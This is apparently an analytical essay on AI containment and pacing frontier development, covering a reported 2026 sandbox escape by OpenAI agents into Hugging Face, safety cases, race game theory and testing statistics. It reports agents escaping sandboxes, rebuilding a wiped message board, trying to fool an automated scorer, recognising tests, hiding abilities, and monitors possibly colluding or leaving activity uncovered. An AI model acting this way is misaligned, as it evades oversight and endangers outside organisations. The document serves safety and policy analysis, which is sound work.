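Biologists who experiment on dangerous viruses work under strict rules to prevent leaks, while no such rules cover AI agents, as CNN's Hadas Gold pointed out in *What went wrong* (2026). In the United States, a laboratory must register with the government before holding the Ebola virus, and a nuclear plant needs a licence before it starts up, so both must satisfy an outside body first. Bengio asked the Security Council for similar licensing for frontier AI, along with compulsory liability insurance.

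Some of the engineering used in other high-risk industries also applies to AI. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI contractor, used to audit high-risk systems like those in nuclear plants. Khlaaf told Booth that such places often physically disconnect their systems from the internet, and that sandboxes, which rely on software, are "notoriously insecure". Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, suggested to Gold that developers might send engineers to a data centre to plug in a test network by hand.

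That could work for a hacking test, but not for an agent whose job is to answer email or repair a live website. A laboratory never needs its virus to leave, whereas much of an agent's value comes from reaching other systems.

Unlike a virus, an AI agent can look for gaps in its containment. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio explains that trial-and-error training produces systems that search for whatever actions are likely to achieve a goal, and that they search better when the models are larger and trained for longer. An agent that keeps trying until it gets past one barrier, and then starts on the next, can make a common safety calculation meaningless. The calculation assumes that barriers fail independently, so three that each fail one time in a hundred would all fail together one time in a million. OpenAI wiped its agents' message board when it rebuilt the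 service in July, and Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting.

Bengio told a UN meeting that the barriers include people, whom a capable system might persuade to help it (*Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum*, 2026). He added that if capabilities keep growing and alignment remains unsolved, some systems will almost certainly be smart enough to get through the defences.

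Approval also goes out of date faster for AI than for pathogens, which is awkward for the containment-first view. A room that can safely hold the Ebola virus this year can probably hold it next year, but a sandbox that held one model may not hold its successor. The UN's scientific panel on AI warned in September 2026 that preventing an incident now offers no assurance of control over more capable systems.

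Failure to contain a model is more informative than success. After the July breach, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, asked what to expect from much more powerful models if this one could not be contained. A developer that cannot contain its current model has little reason to expect that it can contain a stronger one. Containing the current model is therefore best treated as a minimum condition for scaling, with new checks once the stronger model exists.

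### What if no containment is perfect?

Even approved facilities can leak. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a laboratory site at Pirbright in England and infected cattle on nearby farms. An OpenAI employee told Booth that it is "impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do". If secure containment means escape is impossible, the containment-first view rules out every capable model, much as a right against all risk would forbid driving.

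The usual reply is to state how much risk is tolerable. In the certification scheme of *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), someone other than the developer has to publicly set the acceptable failure rate before a system can pass or fail a test. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) divides the work similarly. Governments decide how severe an impact they will accept, and developers have to demonstrate that their models are safe enough.

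Suppose a government barred any developer from exposing outsiders to an expected loss of more than $20 million a year. If an escape would cost $2 billion, the developer would have to show that the yearly chance of one is at most 1%. The developer in the earlier example had only reduced the chance to 4% after six months, so it would have to keep working, however much each further month cost. A comparison of costs and benefits alone might let it launch. The case for a fixed limit therefore depends on the outsiders' claim not to bear an unfair risk, or on distrust of developers' own calculations.

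Choosing the number is hard. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists defining acceptable risk for frontier AI in terms tied to actual harm as an unsolved problem. Some people also reject the idea that any number is acceptable for the worst outcomes. Bengio's October 2026 essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* includes the line "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable" in a passage about what he and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Security Council. Taken literally, that line would rule out a model with a one-in-a-trillion chance of catastrophe. A limit that no developer can show it meets amounts to a ban, even if its supporters call it a safety standard.

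### A halt or conditions?

The best-known call for a halt is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human, until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people signed it, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that this was a call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause proposed in a 2023 open letter.

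The Statement is narrower than the containment-first view, because developers could keep scaling as long as they stopped short of superintelligence. For superintelligence itself it is stricter, because even perfect containment would not be enough without public support.

In his September speech, Bengio set out what developers should have to demonstrate. In November he told CBS News, in *We're racing towards huge dangers*, that the urgent task was to stop the advance toward more capable systems that "we're not sure how to control". The two positions are consistent if no developer can currently demonstrate what he asked for, and he said in the same interview that companies don't really know how to deal with misalignment. He left open what kind of slowdown and regulation would be right.

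Khlaaf and Hobbhahn both criticised the state of containment when they spoke to Booth, but neither called for a halt or for proof of containment before scaling. Khlaaf also objects to talk of AI going "rogue". She says that OpenAI directed its models to do a task and gave them the access to do it, and that few people understand how limited sandboxes are. A developer might try to answer this engineering complaint by building better sandboxes while it continues to scale.

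## Can containment be built alongside more capable systems?

In practice, the parallel view means building better sandboxes while continuing to scale. Its supporters claim that this will make outsiders safer, or better off overall, even if containment isn't good enough today. The most influential argument in public debate is that if a careful developer stops, a less careful one may take the lead. Four other arguments concern what developers can learn, build and deliver by continuing.

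### Testing safeguards on models that can beat them

A sandbox may hold a weak model only because the model never looks for a way out, in which case a successful test reveals very little about the sandbox. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a related point in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He thinks the pause in AI development that many people wanted in 2023 made little sense then, because models could not yet act coherently as agents or carry out cyberattacks. In his view, studying their dangers at that stage was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

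The July breach fits this argument. Nobody at OpenAI knew about the flaws in its isolation until agents used them, and a weaker model would not have found them.

But the argument only shows that developers need a model that can defeat their containment, and they have had one since at least July 2026. Until they can reliably contain that model, they can learn from it without building a stronger one. Amodei reaches much the same conclusion, calling current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The argument also doesn't excuse tests that endanger strangers, just as the need for crash tests doesn't excuse running them on public roads.

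A sandbox that contains today's model may not contain the next one, so developers have a good reason to scale in small steps and check containment after each step.

### Handing the security work to models

Few people know how to make AI systems safe, and they work slowly. In an essay on restraining AI development, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, gives this as a central reason for having AI systems do alignment research. The same reasoning applies to containment. A model that can find flaws in Hugging Face's servers can look for them in its own developer's sandbox, and many copies of it can read agents' records around the clock. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon.

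But the same skills also speed up the building of the next model. Amodei reports that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because models increasingly help build their successors. If models make safety research and capability research ten times faster, a developer gets through ten years of both in one year. The balance between the two stays the same, but people have a tenth of the time to review results, install fixes and pass laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello, because they move so slowly.

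Developers also need to be able to trust the work, and Carlsmith notes that any AI system used for safety has to be safe itself. The July agents tried to fool an automated scorer, and a model assigned a security review could similarly try to fool its developers. Models are safer to use for finding flaws in a sandbox than for certifying that it has none, because an engineer can reproduce a reported flaw more easily than confirm that none remain.

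A developer can use its current models for security work without building stronger ones first. Carlsmith favours restraint on development but still wants AI systems to do alignment research, which he regards as the main use for the extra time.

### Do defenders need what attackers have?

In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. If defenders get a capable model before attackers do, they can fix flaws before anyone exploits them. Hugging Face used AI to detect and investigate the July break-in.

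Attackers and defenders with the same tools still aren't evenly matched, because an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to close all of them. A fix also helps only the organisations that install it. A dental clinic with no security staff gains little from the existence of a model that could find its weak spots. In July, the attackers were OpenAI's own agents, and Hugging Face needed a better defence because OpenAI was running a test it did not monitor. It would therefore be odd for OpenAI to cite defenders' needs as a reason to scale up before fixing its tests.

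The argument is strongest for capabilities that already exist, which a developer can share early with defenders. It justifies building something more capable mainly when someone else is about to do so, and in that case it depends on the argument from competition.

### What delay costs

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, each year of delay will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

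Carlsmith shows how to weigh those lives against the danger, drawing on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on superintelligence. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. Suppose, generously, that a safe superintelligence would prevent all those deaths. A year's delay then exposes the average living person to a 0.75% chance of dying. The delay is roughly worth it if a year of safety research cuts the chance that superintelligence kills everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points.

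On this reasoning, whether to wait depends on how fast the risk falls, and a high risk alone does not justify waiting. To take invented figures, suppose research would cut a 10% risk to 7% in the first year, to 5% in the second and to 4.5% in the third. Two years of delay would be worth it, but a third would not, because it would lower the risk by only half a percentage point.

Bostrom concludes that delays of more than a few years rarely benefit the people alive today. Carlsmith would often wait longer, because he also counts future generations. For those generations, the relevant harm from delay is the chance that some other disaster ends civilisation first, which he puts at about 0.1% a year. By that measure, the third year of delay in the example would also be worthwhile.

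These sums probably exaggerate how much would be lost by waiting, since they are based on the assumption that all the benefits depend on the dangerous system. Existing models and narrower ones could do some of the medical work during a delay, though Carlsmith expects them to achieve less than some advocates hope. The sums also combine all of humanity into one group that bears the risk and receives the benefits, so they leave out the complaint of an outsider like Hugging Face. The earlier comparison of a six-month delay with the loss from one escape is a better guide when the risk is break-ins rather than extinction.

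One version of the containment-first view demands near-certainty before the next step, however long that takes. A serious objection to this version is that it ignores the losses from each further year of delay.

### If a careful developer stops

None of these arguments rules out waiting for a while, but the argument from competition is meant to. The argument is that if one American company stops, another will take the lead, and if all of them stop, a Chinese company will. The world would then get equally capable models from less careful developers.

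Carlsmith gives a simple example in which two countries are racing to build superintelligence. The risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if neither rushes. The same figures can describe two developers that each believe they are the more careful one.

Suppose each developer values a safe world that it leads at 100, one that its rival leads at 40, one that they reach slowly together at 70, and catastrophe at 0. If both rush, each has an even chance of finishing first.

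| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A 63, B 63 | A 16, B 50 |
| **A rushes** | A 50, B 16 | A 33, B 33 |

When both wait, for example, each has a 90% chance of a world worth 70, for an expected value of 63. If A expects B to rush, A does better by rushing too (33 versus 16). But if A expects B to wait, A does better by waiting (63 versus 50), because a lead isn't worth an extra 40 percentage points of risk.

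Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the other will turn up. Carlsmith complains that people too readily assume a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing whatever the other does. A prisoner's dilemma can arise if waiting reduces the risk less. Suppose the risk is still 40% when both wait. Joint waiting is then worth only 42 to each, so A would rather rush if B waits, even though both prefer 42 to the 33 they get when both race.

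*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuller model of two states, in which racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both states race if they are nearly level and winning seems worth everything, and both pause out of self-interest if each fears catastrophe enough. Between these extremes, some cases resemble the stag hunt, and in others the leader pauses while the laggard sees a chance to overtake and races.

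Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the gloomier conclusion that the prospect of even an enormous catastrophe may deter nobody. A disaster that would hit both sides whoever caused it makes going first and going second worse by the same amount, so it doesn't change which is better. Tan differs from Roussel and colleagues mainly in assuming that the race is already under way and that the rival will keep accelerating, so only the column of the table where B rushes applies. Tan proposes making developers pay for unsafe deployment, and sharing the winner's gains so that coming second is less bad.

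Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race. The evidence from the months after the Hugging Face breach is mixed. Amodei called for slower progress, the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed, and Anthropic later delayed training a model, but none of the companies left the race.

### When does stopping alone lower the risk?

The payoffs show what the developers would want, but an outsider needs to know whether the total danger falls when one developer stops and the other continues.

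If one developer stops deploying its agents, the overall risk of an ordinary escape usually falls. Suppose developer A's agents have a 5% chance each year of harming an outsider and developer B's have a 10% chance, independently of each other. With both running, the chance of at least one such escape is 14.5%. If A stops, it falls to 10%. Stopping would increase the overall risk only if it pushed B's own risk above 14.5%, perhaps because A's customers and engineers move to B and B scales up faster.

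Withdrawing can increase the risk, however, if the outcome depends only on which developer finishes first. With Carlsmith's figures, an even race carries a 55% risk, which rises to 60% if A withdraws. This assumes that A is the safer of the two developers, and developers tend to believe this about themselves even though it can't be true of all of them.

| Type of risk | Both continue | Only A stops |
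|---|---|---|
| Separate escapes; B carries on as before | 14.5% | 10% |
| Separate escapes; B speeds up and its risk rises to 16% | 14.5% | 16% |
| One winner; A's risk is 50% and B's is 60% | 55% | 60% |
| One winner; A's risk is really 65% | 62.5% | 60% |

The known escapes of 2026 count as separate escapes. If OpenAI's agents had not broken into Hugging Face, no rival's agents would have done so instead. The danger to outsiders would almost certainly have fallen if OpenAI had suspended its hacking tests in June until it understood the agents' behaviour.

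A developer that is ahead can slow down until its rival has nearly caught up and use the time for safety work, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead." The size of the lead limits how much time this provides. A developer that drops out of the race can still publish safety research for the others to use.

### What verification changes

In the stag hunt with the payoffs above, A waits only if it is at least 57% sure that B is waiting too. Suppose inspectors have an 80% chance of catching a secret rush early enough for A to start again. A then loses much less if it trusts B wrongly, so it needs to be only 21% sure.

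Inspection can also remove the temptation to cheat. In the prisoner's dilemma version, joint waiting is worth 42 and a secret rush is worth 50. If inspectors have more than a 47% chance of catching the rush in time, it is worth less than waiting.

Within one country, each company could submit a safety case to a government regulator, which would keep the details from competitors and decide whether the next step could go ahead. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this arrangement. It makes the argument from competition between American companies much weaker, since the same law can apply to all of them.

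Checking is much harder between the United States and China. Large data centres are difficult to hide, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them, but better algorithms are far easier to conceal. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. If AI-run research doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, those times would halve.

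Approving new models jointly could also expose American secrets to China. International inspectors would need to know how an American model worked before they could judge it safe, and some might pass that information on.

Carlsmith concludes that an international pause could probably hold for a few years, but he has serious doubts about one lasting decades. He also fears that enforcing it could concentrate power in a single government or project, or that democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian states.

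### Does "others would do it anyway" remove the duty?

A developer may be wrong to build a dangerous system even if a rival would build the same one. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who needs work and is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons. If George refuses, a keener researcher will take the job and make faster progress. Someone who counts only results would tell him to accept. Williams objected that this leaves out each person's special responsibility for what he does himself. Carlsmith mentions that a developer might leave the AI race for a similar reason, refusing to be the one that destroys humanity even if someone else would do it.

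The excuse that others would build the same model covers building it but not running it carelessly, even for people who judge actions only by their results. A haulage firm that sends exhausted drivers onto the road cannot defend itself by saying that a competitor would otherwise have carried the goods. Similarly, competition might justify OpenAI in training a model that can hack, but not in testing it without a monitor.

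Competition can still affect what a duty of care requires. If stopping would expose the same outsiders to greater danger, a developer may be right to continue, but it should have evidence that it is safer than its rival and that the rival would take its place. Without that evidence, competition may reduce the developer's blame for failing in its duty, but it doesn't justify the failure. A developer that believes it can't stop alone has good reason to support rules that would slow all developers.

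### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei supports such rules. In his two essays, he argues that developers should continue, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. In September he said he had changed pace because models were speeding up the development of their successors and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

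His plan has three steps. First, companies would let independent evaluators work inside them, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would help because some of these agreements raise legal problems. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of possible cooperation with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

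AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to create the tools for pacing AI development.

In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He proposed laws that would require testing and audits and set speed limits, to prevent models from fully taking over the work of improving AI.

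He also defended Anthropic's position as a leading company. He argued that a leading company can start a "race to the top" because its good practices attract recruits and rivals then copy them. He conceded that being ahead also speeds up the field.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, supports several of these proposals but objects that Amodei asserts the most important premise without arguing for it. Mowshowitz says Amodei doesn't explain why Anthropic can build such systems safely, or how it would find out that it couldn't and then stop. He adds that a company can set an example on safety while in second place. He had made a related complaint in January, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, that Amodei assumed others would go ahead regardless.

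Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. The answer would show how much the case against pausing depends on competition, because someone who would reject even a universal pause must be relying on the benefits of AI or on confidence in its safety.

Other critics distrust the people making the argument. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf agrees that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he observes that Amodei is not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf also points out that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent for evaluators, are effective only because governments can impose serious penalties.

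Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes the plan as a way to raise rivals' costs, since a rule Anthropic has already adopted becomes an advantage once the state imposes it on competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* likewise warns that heavy regulation would crush new companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

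If a company stands to gain from a rule, that is a reason to look closely at who writes and enforces it, but it isn't evidence that the danger is imaginary. Il Foglio also makes a stronger objection, that Amodei does not explain how he got from the July breach to a takeover of the internet within a year. Much of the plan's urgency depends on that forecast.

Within hours, President Trump rejected the call to slow down. He said that "whoever wins AI wins" and that "very negative forces" were bringing up things that would not happen, according to Business Day's *Trump dismisses ‘very negative forces’ warning over AI risks* (2026). He then called attempts to limit AI part of a "sick conspiracy" and described himself as the only guardrail AI needed, according to The Irish Times' *Donald Trump says attempts to limit artificial intelligence* (2026). At the end of September he signed a voluntary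 safety accord with six companies and said that AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

David Sacks, who designed the administration's light-touch approach to AI, told the companies to go ahead and slow down but to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission, according to *Κόντρα στο ρεύμα ο Τραμπ* on the Greek news site Reporter.gr. His reply is fair where a company could make its own tests safer, but less convincing about a joint slowdown, because competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break antitrust law.

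Chinese state media were hostile too. The Global Times, quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described the proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development, preserve American dominance and exclude China from global AI governance. Amodei's plan invites this reading, since he wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States restricts China's access to chips.

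The New Indian Express applies the model of Roussel and colleagues to this tension. It argues that a leader that pauses while the laggard races can change the laggard's mind by persuading it that catastrophe would be worse than it thought, and that cutting the laggard's supply of chips does not do that. This simplifies the model a little, because the size of the gap between the two also affects what each does. But the model implies that talk of total victory makes a pause harder, since both sides are more willing to race when winning seems worth everything. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, doubts that winning is worth that much. He accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small lead in AI models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter.

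Verification is the weakest part of the plan. Amodei models his speed limit on the Cold War agreement that capped missiles. Satellites could count missiles, but as The New Indian Express points out, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one where it is answering questions about recipes. There has been a little progress on communication. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed a White House agreement with China on a hotline for reporting incidents.

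### Could better safeguards make the eventual failure worse?

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne raise a different worry about building containment alongside more capable systems. They compare AI development to a climb that will end in a fall, and safety measures to equipment that makes the fall worse by letting the climber get higher first.

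According to one argument, safety work can do more harm than good if three assumptions hold: AI systems will eventually fail, a more powerful system does more harm when it fails, and safety measures let systems become more powerful before they fail. For example, poor containment might fail next year and cost outsiders $10 million, while better containment might hold for five years and then fail with a model that does $20 billion of damage.

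This comparison assumes that the early failure prevents the later one. If the developer cleans up after the small escape and keeps scaling, outsiders may suffer both. That is closer to what happened in July, when OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days after opening a security incident. An early failure helps only if people learn enough from it to change course. A developer can also learn the same lessons from a staged failure that hurts no one, by letting a model attack a sandbox inside a second, physically disconnected network.

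The harm an AI system can cause doesn't have to grow in step with its capabilities. Some safeguards, such as backups, narrow permissions and a quick way to halt the system, limit the damage after an escape, although a sufficiently capable model might get around them too.

Whether failure is inevitable depends on how the risk changes over time. With a constant 4% chance of a disastrous escape each year, the chance of at least one in 50 years is about 87%. But if safeguards improve fast enough to halve the yearly chance every year, from 4% to 2% to 1% and so on, the total chance of an escape stays below 8%, however long development continues. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne anticipate this kind of optimism and doubt that safety measures can be good enough to justify it.

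So the argument identifies a real danger in the parallel view, that developers will treat each partial success as permission to build something more powerful, but it doesn't show that they should leave their sandboxes weak. The containment-first view reduces this danger by requiring proof before the next step. It doesn't remove the danger, because a developer that passes a flawed test will still go on to build systems that are just as powerful.

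### Are safeguards gaining or falling behind?

The two views differ on whether safeguards improve faster than the capabilities they have to contain. Amodei thinks safeguards risk falling behind at the present pace of development but could keep up if it slowed.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI took days to notice the escape in July and minutes to notice the one in September, but it still needed more than two hours to stop the September agent.

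Faster alarms alone would not be enough, because agents are getting faster too. If a developer halves the time it takes to stop an escaped agent while agents become four times as fast, the next one to escape can do twice as much before anyone stops it. Supporters of the parallel view expect containment to start outpacing agents as models take over more of the security work. On the containment-first view, a developer should have to show this has happened before building the next model.

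## What evidence would show that containment is secure enough?

Nobody can check a claim that containment is "secure" until the developer states which system it has to contain, in what setting, for how long, and how often it is allowed to fail. For example, a sandbox that contains a coding assistant for a weekend may not contain a skilled hacking model for a year.

The failure rate also needs a unit. A 0.1% chance of an escape per year is a strict limit, but a 0.1% chance per run would allow about 1,000 escapes in a million runs. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) recommends a lower limit when an escape could do more damage, as in aviation, where worse outcomes must be rarer to be acceptable.

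### Building a safety case

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the safety case in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Clymer and colleagues adapted it to advanced AI. In their version, the developer describes the whole system, including the software and staff around the model, and lists the outcomes it must prevent. The developer then justifies its assumptions about the setting, divides the system into parts and argues that no part alone is likely to cause one of those outcomes. Finally, it considers what could go wrong when the parts interact.

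One proposal covers catastrophes, such as billions of dollars in damage, and gives 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of one. The Hugging Face breach would not have counted as a catastrophe. A containment case therefore needs to cover a broader list of outcomes, or a developer could meet the standard while its agents broke into other companies.

The developer can argue that its model is too weak to do the harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would behave well even without them. For very powerful systems, Clymer and colleagues add a fourth option, relying on the advice of trustworthy AI. Once a model can hack, the developer can no longer plausibly argue that it is too weak. In a containment case, the developer argues that the safeguards would hold even if the model did its best to get past them.

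Suppose a developer wants to put a hacking model through 10,000 practice attacks on a test network over four weeks. The developer claims that the chance of at least one attack affecting an outside computer in that time is below 1 in 1,000. It supports this with four narrower claims.

| Narrower claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The test network has no connection to any other network | Engineers inspect the cables and settings, and a separate team tries to get out | Somebody may change a setting after the inspection |
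| Nothing on the network would help an attacker elsewhere | Staff search it for real passwords and customer data | The search finds only the kinds of secret that staff thought of |
| Monitors notice attempts to get out | Staff stage attempts and count the alarms | A real attempt may look different from a staged one |
| Staff can stop a run before an attempt succeeds | Managers hold unannounced drills at night | The model may need less time than the staff do |

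The developer still has to explain why this evidence supports the main claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published framework that omits this explanation and goes straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. In the example, a four-minute drill is reassuring only if the developer can also explain why four minutes is fast enough.

A narrower claim can also be only partly true. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research estimated that OpenAI's monitoring could cover only about 75% to 94% of the internal agent activity they examined, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. If monitors with that coverage caught 99% of the escape attempts in the activity they covered, they would catch between 74% and 93% of all attempts, and fewer if agents could tell which activity was not monitored. The estimate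 describes the monitoring system as it stood by 21 July 2026, and OpenAI was already expanding the system.

Feakins and colleagues make the more basic complaint that most safety cases for AI amount to the developer looking for problems at the end and not finding any. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests are only part of the evidence. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case that a developer writes to justify a decision it has already made.

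Clymer and colleagues suggest that outside experts write an opposing "risk case", which would in effect put the system on trial. Feakins and colleagues object that British defence authorities considered risk cases and rejected them. The underlying idea is still sound, because a developer that wants to scale has more reason to look for supporting evidence than for gaps. Someone else should therefore look for the gaps.

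Safety cases have since moved from research into company policy. The UK's AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024 and has published sample arguments. Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention safety cases in their safety frameworks. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. OpenAI adopted the idea in autumn 2026 for the reinforcement learning stage of training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI can easily match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

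### How many clean tests are enough?

If a model makes 300 independent attempts to escape a sandbox and all of them fail, its escape rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, all 300 attempts would fail about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049), so the test rules out only higher rates at the usual 95% confidence level. A 1% rate would mean about 10,000 escapes in a million attempts.

Dividing 3 by the number of clean tests gives roughly the highest failure rate that is still consistent with the results. To support a rate below one in a million, a developer would need about three million clean runs, three times as many as the million it wanted to vouch for. Each run could endanger outsiders if the sandbox were weak.

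Small tests easily miss rare failures. Anthropic's review of its hacking tests found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs. At that rate, a batch of 300 runs would contain no break-ins almost 99% of the time.

The calculation also holds only if each run is an independent trial. Four of Anthropic's six break-ins came from a single test, in which a fictional company shared its name with a real one. If 300 runs consist of 10 tasks repeated 30 times, and the model does much the same thing each time, the developer has closer to 10 independent trials. With no escapes in 10 trials, the escape rate could still be as high as 26%.

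### Safeguards with a weakness in common

Engineers avoid running millions of tests by combining safeguards. If three independent safeguards each fail once in 100 attempts, all three fail together only once in a million. About 300 tests of each safeguard without a failure would seem to support that figure, so 900 tests appear to be enough in place of three million.

Combining safeguards greatly reduces risk only if they fail independently. Suppose three safeguards would otherwise all fail together once in a million attempts, but they rely on the same login system, which fails once in 1,000 attempts and disables all three. The overall failure rate is then about 1,001 in a million, almost all of it from the login system. Adding a fourth safeguard that uses the same login system would barely change the total, whereas halving the login system's failure rate would nearly halve it. The developer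 could easily overlook the problem, because a one-in-1,000 failure has about a 74% chance of never occurring in 300 tests.

Testing each safeguard alone can also miss weaknesses that arise in combination. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that in 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that acts on a user's behalf. CAISI first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then found a way to combine them with another kind of attack. The combined attack worked about half the time.

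Safeguards can also be linked in a less obvious way when an AI monitor is built from the same model as the agent it watches. The monitor may have the same blind spots as the agent, and might even help it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) cites a warning from Anthropic that models used as scorers could cooperate with a model in training to conceal its misalignment. A developer that claims to have three independent safeguards should therefore have to show that they use different models, logins and staff, or else count the risk from whatever they share.

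### Why a clean test can mislead

Even a large, well-designed test shows only how a system behaves under the test's conditions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure the results reveal much about other settings.

The most important change in conditions is a new model. In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned training run while it used smaller runs to check its safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). This was a sensible precaution, but a smaller run cannot reveal an ability that appears only in the larger one. OpenAI's September guidelines partly address this problem by recommending repeated attacks on the sandboxes using versions of the model saved during the training run, The Indian Express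 reports. The attacker is then nearly as capable as the model the sandbox has to contain, and the developer can stop training if a saved version escapes.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Charnock and colleagues report that during one phase of training of o3, which OpenAI released in 2025, the share of cases in which the model voiced a suspicion that it was being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises the test in 20% of 300 clean runs, the other 240 still limit its rate of misbehaviour to about 1.2%. If it recognises the test in 90%, only 30 runs count and the limit rises to 9.5%. Developers may not know how many tests a model recognised, because it can recognise one without mentioning it.

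The error can also go the other way. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed, the models mostly mistook real systems for part of an exercise, so believing that nothing was real may have made them more willing to attack.

A sandbox can appear secure in a test only because the model didn't try to escape. Instructing the model to escape avoids much of this problem, because the test then measures whether the sandbox holds. The test is still unreliable if the model deliberately holds back, and experiments have shown that models can hide dangerous abilities in this way.

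Tests of a model's intentions are less developed. Charnock and colleagues describe a version of Claude that readily joined a simulated attack on Hugging Face but that Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not identify as severely misaligned. Poor tests can also exaggerate danger. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute found that many tests for scheming (covert action against a developer's wishes) relied on anecdotes and had no control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. Researchers replied that extreme scenarios show what a model is capable of. Such scenarios can disprove a claim that a model never does something, but they don't show how often it would do it in ordinary use.

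Undiscovered flaws are the hardest to allow for. Two teams can roughly estimate how many there are by searching separately and comparing their lists, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and the other finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The first team found two-thirds of the second team's flaws, so it may have found two-thirds of all flaws, which would make 30 in total. Together the teams found 25, so about five would remain. But this assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. A flaw too subtle for either team does not affect the estimate, and a more capable model might find it.

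### Who should judge the case?

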